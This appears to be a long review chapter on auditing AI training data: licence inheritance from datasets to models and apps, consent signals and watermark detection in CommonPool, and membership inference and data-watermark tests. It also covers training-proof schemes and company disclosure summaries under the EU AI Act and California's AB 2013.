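1. The model's publisher trains it on wukong100m, names the dataset in the model's metadata and labels the model Apache-2.0.
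2. The developer sees the Apache-2.0 label, builds the search tool with the model and releases the tool under the MIT licence. The shop then uses it to sell chairs.

At step 1, the dataset's licence and the model's licence are both in machine-readable fields, so Hugging Face could detect the conflict and warn the publisher. The same check at step 2 would miss the problem, because it would compare Apache-2.0 with MIT, and both allow commercial use. Catching it there would require a record that links the search tool to the model and the model to the dataset. Neither check would work if the publisher had not named the dataset, and most publishers don't.

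Step 2 is easier to check when the model still has its restriction. The GitHub application ai-gradio uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, whose licence prohibits commercial use, but the application has no declared licence, so nothing there warns businesses about the restriction. Software could detect the restriction by looking up the model's label. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, no existing tool follows licences from Hugging Face to GitHub. The SPDX and CycloneDX formats can describe the whole chain, but nothing fills them in automatically.

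### Whether a missing notice is a legal breach

A missing licence notice is not always a breach. A photographer who publishes a dataset of her own pictures and labels it MIT without attaching the licence breaks no duty, because the conditions bind the people who copy her work, but she leaves them unsure what she permits. The 2.3 per cent pass rate therefore measures how often datasets have complete documents, not how many publishers obeyed the law.

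A licence may require a notice to accompany copies of a dataset, but it is less clear what it requires of someone who trains a model on that dataset. Longpre and colleagues write in their licence audit that it remains unsettled whether a trained model counts as a derivative of its data. In the United States, fair use might also make a licence unnecessary, though they expect this defence to be weaker for datasets that people created specifically for training, because that is their intended use.

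The case for a breach is strongest when someone redistributes the work itself, for example by copying a model's files into a product without the notice. Jewitt and colleagues note that courts in the United States and France have enforced open-source licence conditions. But they identified applications by code that loads a model by name, and such code often downloads the model from Hugging Face when run. A project that contains no copy of the model arguably has nothing to attach the notice to, so the study does not establish that 94 per cent of the links from models to applications infringe copyright.

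Restrictions that seem to vanish need the same caution. An application's MIT licence covers the developer's own code and need not match the licence of a model that the code loads. The number of conflicts an audit finds therefore depends heavily on its rules for which licences can be combined. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of rules for links from models to applications.

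| Rules | Links in conflict |
|---|---|
| the researchers' own | 35.5% |
| the EU's Licensing Assistant | 3.2% |
| an earlier study of models in software | 1.1% |

Most of the difference comes from licences written for AI models, such as the Responsible AI Licences, which account for about 85 per cent of the conflicts under the researchers' rules. These licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms, even if its own code has another licence. Rules written for ordinary software don't cover this requirement, so 1.1 per cent is probably too low. But the higher figure counts links between incompatible licence categories, and no lawyer checked whether each of those 128,568 links broke a licence.

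### Consent signals in CommonPool

Datasets from the open web rarely have a licence for each item, so auditors have to look for other signs of what the owner wanted. In their November 2025 audit of CommonPool, Lee and colleagues searched for copyright notices in the captions, the text visible in the images and the copyright field of the image files. They also looked for watermarks and read the terms of service and robots.txt files of the sites that hosted the images.

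In the smaller of their two English samples, 4.8 million images were still available.

| Where the copyright notice was | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| Text in the picture | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| Copyright field in the file | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| At least one of these | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The first three rows add up to 123,843, which is 747 more than the number of different images with a notice, so at most 747 of these images (0.6 per cent) had notices in more than one place. A developer who checked only the copyright field would have missed about 14,000 images, and one who checked only captions would have missed over 112,000. The larger sample gave almost the same rates, and from these the researchers estimate that about 122 million images in all of CommonPool have such a notice.

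These notices are weak evidence about consent to AI training. A line such as "© 2019" claims ownership but doesn't mention training, and the search terms also included Creative Commons licences, which permit some uses. A missing notice also doesn't mean a picture is free to use, because copyright doesn't depend on one.

The terms of service seem to prohibit much more. The researchers read the terms of the 50 domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45 per cent of the sample. About 60 per cent of these images came from domains that ban scraping, but only 3.2 per cent came from domains that unconditionally ban both scraping and AI use. Almost half of the images were stored by content delivery networks or website hosts, whose terms may differ from those of the site that displayed the image.

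About a quarter of the images from the 50 domains came from hosts that barred GPTBot completely, and about 15 per cent from hosts that barred Common Crawl's CCBot. Since Common Crawl follows robots.txt, Lee and colleagues suggest that owners added the CCBot rules after the crawl. Another possible explanation is that the rules already existed but did not apply to the pages Common Crawl visited. The researchers read the robots.txt files of the image hosts, but Common Crawl had visited the pages that displayed the images, which were often on another domain.

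### Errors by annotators and by software

Software that detects watermarks can perform much worse on real datasets than on standard tests. Lee and colleagues labelled 955 CommonPool images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11 per cent (9 to 13 per cent, allowing for sampling error). They tested four detectors on the same images. The best overall found 59 per cent of the watermarked images, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. Another detector had correctly classified 97 per cent of a standard test set, where half the images have watermarks, but on CommonPool it found barely half of the watermarked images. The detectors tended to flag any text in an image as a watermark.

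The scores LAION published to help users remove watermarked images have the same weakness. On 1,308 hand-labelled images from LAION-5B, the usual cut-off flagged 51 per cent of the watermarked ones, and two-thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark.

Licence detection works better when the full text is present. Jewitt and colleagues checked their file-name search against complete scans of 1,089 repositories. The search missed every licence in 15 per cent of the applications but in only 1.4 per cent of the datasets, so search errors can't explain why nearly all datasets lacked a licence text.

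Short labels are harder to interpret. *Don't Trust the Label* lists 765 different licence labels, of which the researchers could classify 270. They report that 62.3 per cent of all chains include at least one part without a declared licence. This figure may be too high, because they counted labels such as "other" as no licence, and a publisher may choose "other" for a custom licence. Annotators could read the custom licences, as those at the Data Provenance Initiative did, but this would take far too long for hundreds of thousands of chains.

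Language models may reduce the work of reading licences. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested software that extracts what a licence permits, forbids and requires. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's findings that are correct with the share of the right answers it finds. Two earlier methods scored 58 and 76 per cent, and the team's own system, built on language models, scored 87. The researchers reported 60 licence conflicts to the projects concerned, and developers confirmed 11. The other 49 aren't necessarily mistakes, since some developers may not have replied.

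Audits also disagree about what counts as a licence conflict, and reading licences more accurately wouldn't resolve this. Wang and colleagues treat MIT and Apache-2.0 as incompatible because their terms on patents and attribution differ, and this pair is among the most common conflicts they report. Both studies that Jewitt and Li led put the two licences in the same permissive category, so they don't count a change from one to the other as a loss.

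A licence label can also be wrong even when software reads it correctly. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label. A licence detector would have reported it as permissive, but an annotator who checked the books' source would have had reason to reject the label.

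## Tests of what can be shown about a model's training data

Most commercial developers keep their corpora private, so an auditor may have only the finished model to examine. Training on a text usually makes a model slightly better at predicting it, and an auditor can look for that improvement. The basic task, called membership inference, is to use access to a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out this task in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

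### How a membership test works

A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. The auditor uses the loss as the test statistic, chooses a threshold and flags every text whose loss falls below it. The true-positive rate is the share of members (texts the developer trained on) that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

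If an auditor tests 10,000 documents and the developer used none of them, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent will flag about 100. If the developer did use some, the reliability of a flag depends on how many, and on the true-positive rate. The table assumes a true-positive rate of 3.8 per cent, the main result of a controlled experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026).

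| Members among 10,000 documents | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 99.8 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |

### Why early results looked too good

To measure these rates, researchers need documents known to be inside or outside the training data, and many picked them by date. The WikiMIA benchmark uses Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onward as non-members. A test can do well on this benchmark without detecting any effect of training, because the two groups mention different years and events.

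*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that "blind" tests, which never query the model, can outperform published membership tests. On the WikiMIA benchmark, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best published test caught 43.2 per cent of members, while a simple program that looked only at which words each page contained caught 94.7 per cent.

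Blind tests, which look only at the text and never at the model, did better than the published tests on all eight benchmarks that Das and colleagues examined. The creators of some of these benchmarks had tried to remove differences between the texts used in training and the texts used for comparison. One benchmark compared papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in February 2023 with papers posted in March. Although only a month separated the two groups, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline. The blind test did only slightly better here (2.7 against 2.5 per cent), but that still means the published result is not evidence of membership.

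A membership test may still work even if the benchmark used to evaluate it was flawed. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using open models whose developers had published the order of the training data. Text that a model had read before a saved checkpoint counted as a member, and text scheduled for later counted as a non-member. Because the developers had shuffled the order, the two groups did not differ systematically, and blind tests did no better than guessing. Six published membership tests also did no better than guessing on Pythia, a family of open models, at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues note that stronger tests have since succeeded elsewhere, but these require training many extra models for comparison.

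### How much one document changes a model

Banaei and colleagues directly measured the effect of training. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs, mostly by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose one document from each pair. They then repeated the 50-billion-token final pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the chosen documents inserted into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

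The main analysis covers new documents that the model read once. In 85 per cent of these pairs, the inserted document gained more from training than its partner, so even one reading has a measurable effect. But that reading raised the probability of each token by only about 2 per cent on average, and the variation between documents was larger, so the test identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Tests without a comparison model identified at most 1.6 per cent.

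Some documents are much easier to detect. The test caught 52 per cent of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange when it used a separate threshold for them. Repetition also makes documents easier to detect. For arXiv papers, the detection rate rose from 6 per cent with one copy to 14 per cent with two, 41 per cent with four and 79 per cent with eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on about 100 pairs. If the marketplace and the blog had copied the chair shop's product description, the copies would make it easier to detect, but the shop couldn't learn from the test which copy the developer had used.

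Later training leaves most of the evidence intact. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe, which turns a raw model into an assistant, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

Few auditors could match these conditions, because nobody outside a closed company has a closely matched model to compare with the company's own. A comparison model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, but building one requires the developer's data and training method. On the other hand, OLMo 2 1B is very small by current standards, and larger models tend to memorise more.

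### Can an outsider know the false-positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't prove to a third party, such as a judge, that a commercial model used a particular work. The error rate that matters in such a case is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], for models f trained without x

where x is the work, T is the test statistic and S is the range of results that leads to an accusation. The probability covers all the models that the same developer might have trained without the work. The auditor has only one model, doesn't know the rest of its training data and can't afford to train it again, so she has no way to find out how often an innocent model would fail her test.

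Auditors usually avoid this problem by testing the model on other documents that the developer can't have used. Documents from a later date have the same flaw as WikiMIA. Unpublished drafts of the same work seem better, but a finished text differs from its drafts, and publication also influences what other people write.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, and a developer had removed every excerpt of the books from its corpus. A model trained on that corpus would still predict the published text better than a version with another name, because the corpus would still contain reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

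Similar documents cause false accusations too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests frequently flag non-members that resemble a member. They describe how an accused company could discredit an auditor's test in court by showing the judge how often it is wrong about such items. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that with text, it may even be unclear what counts as a member. If a developer trained on the marketplace's lightly edited version of the chair description, it would be reasonable to say either that the developer had used the shop's text or that it hadn't.

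*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) partly answers these objections. It treats inclusion in the training data like a medical treatment, and a test on a finished model like a study of patients who were not assigned to treatment at random. Researchers can correct such a study for differences between the groups, here in date or topic, if they have measured all the relevant differences and every kind of document had some chance of being in either group. The corrected figures are averages over many documents, so they can show how well a test works in general but, as Even and colleagues accept, not how training affected an individual document.

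Another approach is to limit the share of flagged documents that were not in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for existing tests that guarantees such a limit. With the limit in place, however, a test may flag almost nothing. When Banaei and colleagues applied a standard method with a limit of 5 per cent, their basic test flagged no documents, even when half of the candidates were in the training data.

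### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues do accept membership tests in which the publisher makes a random choice before publication. The publisher plants a unique random string, called a canary, in the data. The chair shop could proceed as follows:

1. It generates 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot and keeps a record of the list and the draw.
2. It hides the drawn string in the code of its product pages, where crawlers will collect it but customers won't see it.
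3. When a new model appears, the shop measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them, starting with the lowest.

If the developer never trained on the string, the model contains no information about the draw. It may predict some strings better than others for reasons of its own, but the drawn string is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The chance that it comes first is therefore 1 in 1,000, and if it does come first, p = 0.001. More generally, if the shop accuses the developer whenever its string is among the first k of N,

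FPR ≤ k/N

Accepting any of the first ten places would give a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent. The shop doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the corpus, because the randomness comes from the shop's own draw.

A p-value of 0.001 means that an innocent model would produce a match at least this strong about once in 1,000 tests, so a shop that tests 1,000 innocent models should expect about one false match. The p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. The shop must also be able to prove that it drew the string before seeing any results. It could do this by publishing a hash of the list and the drawn string in advance, much as a signed manifest fixes the contents of a dataset. A match shows that the developer trained on the string but not where the string came from. If the marketplace copied the product page with its hidden code, the developer may have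 got the string there while obeying the shop's robots.txt file.

### How many repetitions a canary needs

A model rarely memorises a random string that it has read only once, so publishers who plant one have to repeat it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied how often the string must be repeated. They also tried replacing letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, and they call both kinds of planted mark data watermarks.

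Wei and colleagues also tested a large model, BigScience's BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Its training data included Stack Exchange posts that quoted hashes. A hash looks like a random string, so the researchers could rank each one against newly generated alternatives. Detection became reliable at about 90 occurrences, though some of the longest hashes could be detected after only 12 and the shortest needed more than 100.

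Smaller models need far more repetitions before planted text can be detected. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Medium-length sentences repeated 100 times were undetectable. Longer sentences repeated many more times reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning that a planted sentence scored higher than an unused one about three times in four (guessing would give 0.5). The difference from BLOOM fits Wei and colleagues' finding that watermarks are easier to detect in larger models, though they become harder to detect as the rest of the training data grows.

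A shop with a few hundred product pages could easily reach 90 occurrences, but deduplication may reduce those copies to one. Shilov and Meeus (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, therefore varied the planted text slightly each time, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model memorised the variants nearly as well as exact copies. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) instead uses 25 differently worded passages about an invented fact, such as a pie that doesn't exist. These passed every deduplication filter in the study, while random strings and template-based text each failed at least one. However, people may believe an invented fact and repeat it elsewhere, and a model could then learn it from them, as in the Harry Potter problem.

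Publishers can also hide the mark in the wording. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) use a language model to paraphrase each text, then choose a version about as predictable to another model as the original. They report detecting the marked text even when it made up less than 0.001 per cent of the training data. The method would therefore suit a medium-sized publisher willing to let software rewrite its articles.

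Watermarks seem to survive further training. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) fine-tuned a model on a watermarked dataset and then trained it on 2.94 million unmarked samples. The p-value rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶, which is still overwhelming evidence. But detection is easier after fine-tuning on a marked dataset than after pretraining, where one shop's pages would be a tiny part of the corpus.

None of this helps with data already in circulation. A photographer whose pictures went online ten years ago can't add a random choice to them now. The studies above also tested text, not images. Wei and colleagues point out that a developer who finds a watermark can remove it, and that their test needs token probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide.

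### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper can use dataset inference to test whether a developer trained on its archive. The auditor adds up the weak signals from many documents and compares the total with that of a similar collection the developer can't have used. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. When the only comparison model was an earlier public checkpoint, the auditor needed 87 pairs.

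These small numbers depend on the two collections being alike. When Banaei and colleagues compared unused Stack Exchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly indicated training on the papers in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. Training on other arXiv papers had improved the model's predictions for all papers of that kind. Testing more papers wouldn't help, because the model's predictions would be better for those too.

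*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) shows that even one author's blog posts can differ too much from each other to serve as comparison texts. The paper also warns that a dishonest author could supply unsuitable comparison texts to incriminate a developer. It proposes having a language model write them instead.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested that remedy and two other methods. Part of the study used collections of about 2,000 documents from the Pile, the public corpus used to train Pythia, half of them from Pythia's training data and half from text held back for testing.

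| Method | What the auditor compares the collection with | Correct verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | real unused text of the same kind | 28 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | text written by a model | 12 |
| CoDeC | nothing; it checks whether examples from the collection help the model | 16 |

All four of LLM Dataset Inference's errors were failures to detect data that had been used in training. CoDeC flagged every collection, so it was right half the time. Across the whole study, which covered 25 models and included harder cases, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. In that larger set, LLM Dataset Inference wrongly reported that data had been used when the comparison text was not truly similar. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data remain more reliable than any of these tests.

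Auditors can catch some false accusations that a model was trained on disputed data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models for tabular data, repeats each test on a model that was certainly not trained on the disputed data. If the test also flags that model, the result must come from a difference in the data, not from training on it.

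A more elegant solution uses random strings already in the collection. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) look for hashes, shortened web addresses and similar strings. For each one, they generate 127 alternatives in the same format and check where the real string ranks among them. If the developer never used the collection, the ranks should be evenly spread. With 100 such strings per collection, the test flagged all 31 collections that four open models had trained on and none of the seven that they hadn't.

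Seven clean results can't establish a low false-positive rate, but the method has better theoretical support than ordinary dataset inference because the comparison strings really are random. The auditor has to copy the format exactly, since even a capitalisation mistake leads to false accusations. Common strings are also a problem. The hash of an empty file, for example, appears in many error messages and programs, so a model can recognise it without having been trained on any particular forum. The method suits code repositories and technical forums much better than sites whose pages rarely contain hashes, such as furniture shops.

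When a commercial service hides its token probabilities, an auditor has to work from the text it returns. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a method that uses only the model's most likely completions. That result is for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, so it is weak evidence about current commercial systems.

### Extracting text and tracing it to a corpus

If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, a judge needs little statistics to see the point. Zhang and colleagues count this as sound evidence and estimate the risk of a coincidence as roughly

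FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

where |P| is the number of prompts the auditor might try and |U| is the number of plausible continuations. Suppose only two words were plausible at each of 50 positions. That would give 2⁵⁰ continuations, or about 10¹⁵, and an auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would hit the right one by luck about once in a trillion attempts. Real continuations aren't equally likely, so the formula is only a guide, but it explains why auditors use short prompts and look for long, distinctive passages. A model that writes "solid oak legs and a linen seat" has proved nothing about the chair shop.

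Extracting a text from a model can show that the developer used it, but failing to extract it can't show that the developer didn't, because models don't memorise most of their training data. A model's ability to summarise a text is not equivalent evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's summaries of their books, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it could have learned enough to write them from pages about the books. The legal significance of memorised text is a separate question for the courts.

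When a developer publishes its corpus, anyone can search it for a text instead of having to infer whether the text was included. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and links to the documents containing them. Wei and colleagues used a similar search tool to count their hashes in BLOOM's corpus. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's data before their experiment and discarded 156 supposedly new documents that overlapped with it.

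An exact match between a model's answer and a document in the corpus proves that the passage is in the corpus, but not that the answer came from that document, since the model may have learned the same words elsewhere. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases, and it relies on the developer's statement that this is the corpus it used.

### Proving a declaration about training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model, something a signed manifest can't show.

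The idea builds on an earlier method called proof-of-learning. As *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains, the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the settings, the exact sequence of data and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint, resumes training from it using the data listed in the transcript, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the transcript is false.

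Choi and colleagues add a way for the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Without this commitment, a dishonest developer could try many seeds and pick one that suits an invented history. They also have the verifier check whether a checkpoint predicts unusually well the data listed just before it, because a model temporarily fits data especially well just after training on it. This check takes far less computing than training again. In their experiments, the procedures detected a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

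Banaei and colleagues' later results show how much checkpoints help a verifier. A document's effect rose sharply after the model trained on it, then faded. Documents from roughly the first sixth of the training stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end, which is all an outsider can measure by testing only the finished model.

The computing required depends on how much of the training the verifier repeats. Banaei and colleagues' training stage had 24 checkpoints, so the verifier could divide it into 24 segments. Repeating three would take an eighth of the original computing, but would have only a one-in-eight chance of exposing a developer who had falsified a single segment. Repeating all of them amounts to training the model again, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes. The verifier also needs access to the data and checkpoints, which most developers regard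 as trade secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests using third-party verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy.

Some false claims could still pass verification. Checking that a model fits the declared data confirms that the developer used those data, but not that it used nothing else. A developer could train on a private collection first and start the transcript afterwards, and the verifier would notice only by checking that the first checkpoint is a random starting point. Training runs never repeat exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a small amount of undeclared data might go undetected as a result. Even a perfect transcript would show only that the developer trained on the photographer's picture of the chair, not whether the developer had a licence to use it.

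Cryptographers are working on proofs about training data that a verifier could check without seeing the data or repeating the training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports that existing schemes need a lot of computation, and that some work only for tiny models and another only for one simple type of network. The paper proposes a scheme that could also prove a developer did not use a given item, which statistical tests usually can't do. A shop that has refused to let its content be used for AI training would value such a proof, although it would cover only the exact items the shop asked about, not the marketplace's reworded copies.

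## Reviews of company disclosures about training data

Statistical tests on finished models would matter less if developers described their training data. EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to do so since August 2025, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. Several groups have reviewed what companies have published. The reviewers see only these documents, so they can judge how much a company disclosed but not whether it is true.

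### What the EU template requires

Providers must write the AI Act's summary of training content on the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. The form has three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and selects one of three broad size ranges for each type of data. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one corpus in it can be 10,000 times as large as another. The second section, which is the longest, covers data sources. In the third, the provider describes how it complied with opt-outs and removed illegal content.

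| Source | What the provider has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | whether it has any, and the type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled | crawler names, purposes, behaviour and dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content |
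| User data | whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | the models that generated it |

A public dataset is large if it exceeds 3 per cent of the public data of its type used in training. Large companies list the top 10 per cent of the domains they crawl, while small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. After crawling a million domains, a large company would list 100,000 and a small one 1,000. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, points out that the Commission left unclear whether to rank domains separately for each type of content or all together. This matters to photographers because image files are much larger than text, so a combined ranking by file size would rank sites with many pictures higher.

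The Commission set these levels of detail partly to protect trade secrets. Providers don't have to disclose individual works or the proportions in which they mixed sources. They disclose least about licensed data, because the rightsholders already know about the contracts they signed. But if the chair shop licensed the photographer's picture without having the right to, she is not a party to the contract and won't learn of it from the summary. The required fields also don't cover grounding, so a provider doesn't have to mention pages its assistant reads while answering.

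Models that reached the EU market from 2 August 2025 need a summary of their training data on release. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to supply one for older models, and the AI Office could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026.

### The first five documents

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the form down into 242 metrics, each a small check such as whether the provider has given contact details. A reviewer scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the item's importance. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score measures whether people can find and understand the information.

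By January 2026 the researchers had found four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also scored a file from Microsoft's Phi-4 model repository because it was structured like the template.

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
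| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft called the Phi-4 file a "Data Summary" and did not label it as the summary the AI Act requires. Because Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, the required summary isn't due until August 2027. The low score therefore isn't evidence that Microsoft broke the law, but it seems a fair description of the file. The part on user data is missing, and Microsoft answered one question about data sources by writing only that it follows the laws on personal information.

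The high scores also need some caution, because a provider that ran no crawler answers "no" and gets full marks for transparency on crawled data. In an online comparison of the summaries, Maynard notes that the Apertus developers used public datasets and report running no crawler of their own, while Bria AI reports training only on licensed images. Their scores show that a provider can complete the form well, but a company that also uses private, crawled and user data has far more to disclose.

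For each document, either Blankvoort or Pandit assigned the scores and the other checked them. Because they did not score independently, the absence of disagreement between them is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. The team also chose the weights itself and did not test the framework with rightsholders. The calculation of the overall score is slightly unclear. The paper defines it as the average of the section scores, which would give Apertus 95.2 per cent, though the ranking for transparency is the same either way.

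### What the large providers have published since

All six missing providers have now published at least one summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries in early December 2026. None of the six had a grade above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. That number depends on when two versions count as separate models. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not GPT-5.6 Sol. This might be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna.

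Several of the large providers published only shortly before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained its powers. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) had argued that large developers were presumably exploiting the year in which the duty applied but nobody could enforce it. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements. The dates fit the critics' explanation better than the companies', although a company that found the form difficult might also finish just before the deadline. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

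The summaries are weakest on the sites that companies crawled. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviewed the 39 summaries available in early August and found that no provider named specific websites, although the form has a field for them. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the release they had used. The lab had to search hard for some summaries, including OpenAI's, which was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's documentation.

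OpenAI's later *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the same pattern. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. In the field for domain names, it lists categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". The form offers only "yes" and "no" on licensed data, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other". The summary then describes broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

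OpenAI writes that when it uses public web datasets, it also looks for robots.txt rules against GPTBot, where those rules are available. If it does this consistently, a site owner who blocks GPTBot may also keep their pages out of the material OpenAI takes from Common Crawl.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. Maynard found that Google answered only three of the form's six yes-or-no questions about data sources. For its open model Gemma 4, Google describes the most relevant domains as websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors".

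Common Crawl is the only dataset Anthropic names in its summary for Claude Opus 5. In its score card *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab judged that the company adequately described its crawlers but not what they collected. The lab gave the section on crawled data 65 per cent for transparency and 24 per cent for usefulness. The transparency score also counts clear and consistent wording, which is how a summary can earn a middling score without naming any site.

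### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 applies to generative AI systems that have been publicly available to Californians since January 2022, which is earlier than the EU's first deadline. Developers must post a high-level summary with 12 kinds of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). They must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and the collection period. They must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether they used synthetic data. The law has no equivalent of the EU's list of domains.

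Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, accuses Anthropic and its peers of not taking the law seriously. He infers from the headings and bulleted lists in Anthropic's disclosure that its chatbot Claude wrote the text. Style is weak evidence of authorship, and chatbot-written text can still be accurate. The lack of detail in some disclosures is a better reason for complaint. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which seems to follow the California list, describes "a proprietary mix of textual and image data". The company makes image generators, but it gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", so a photographer can't tell how many pictures it used.

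xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training data law took effect. The company argued that the law violates its right to free speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

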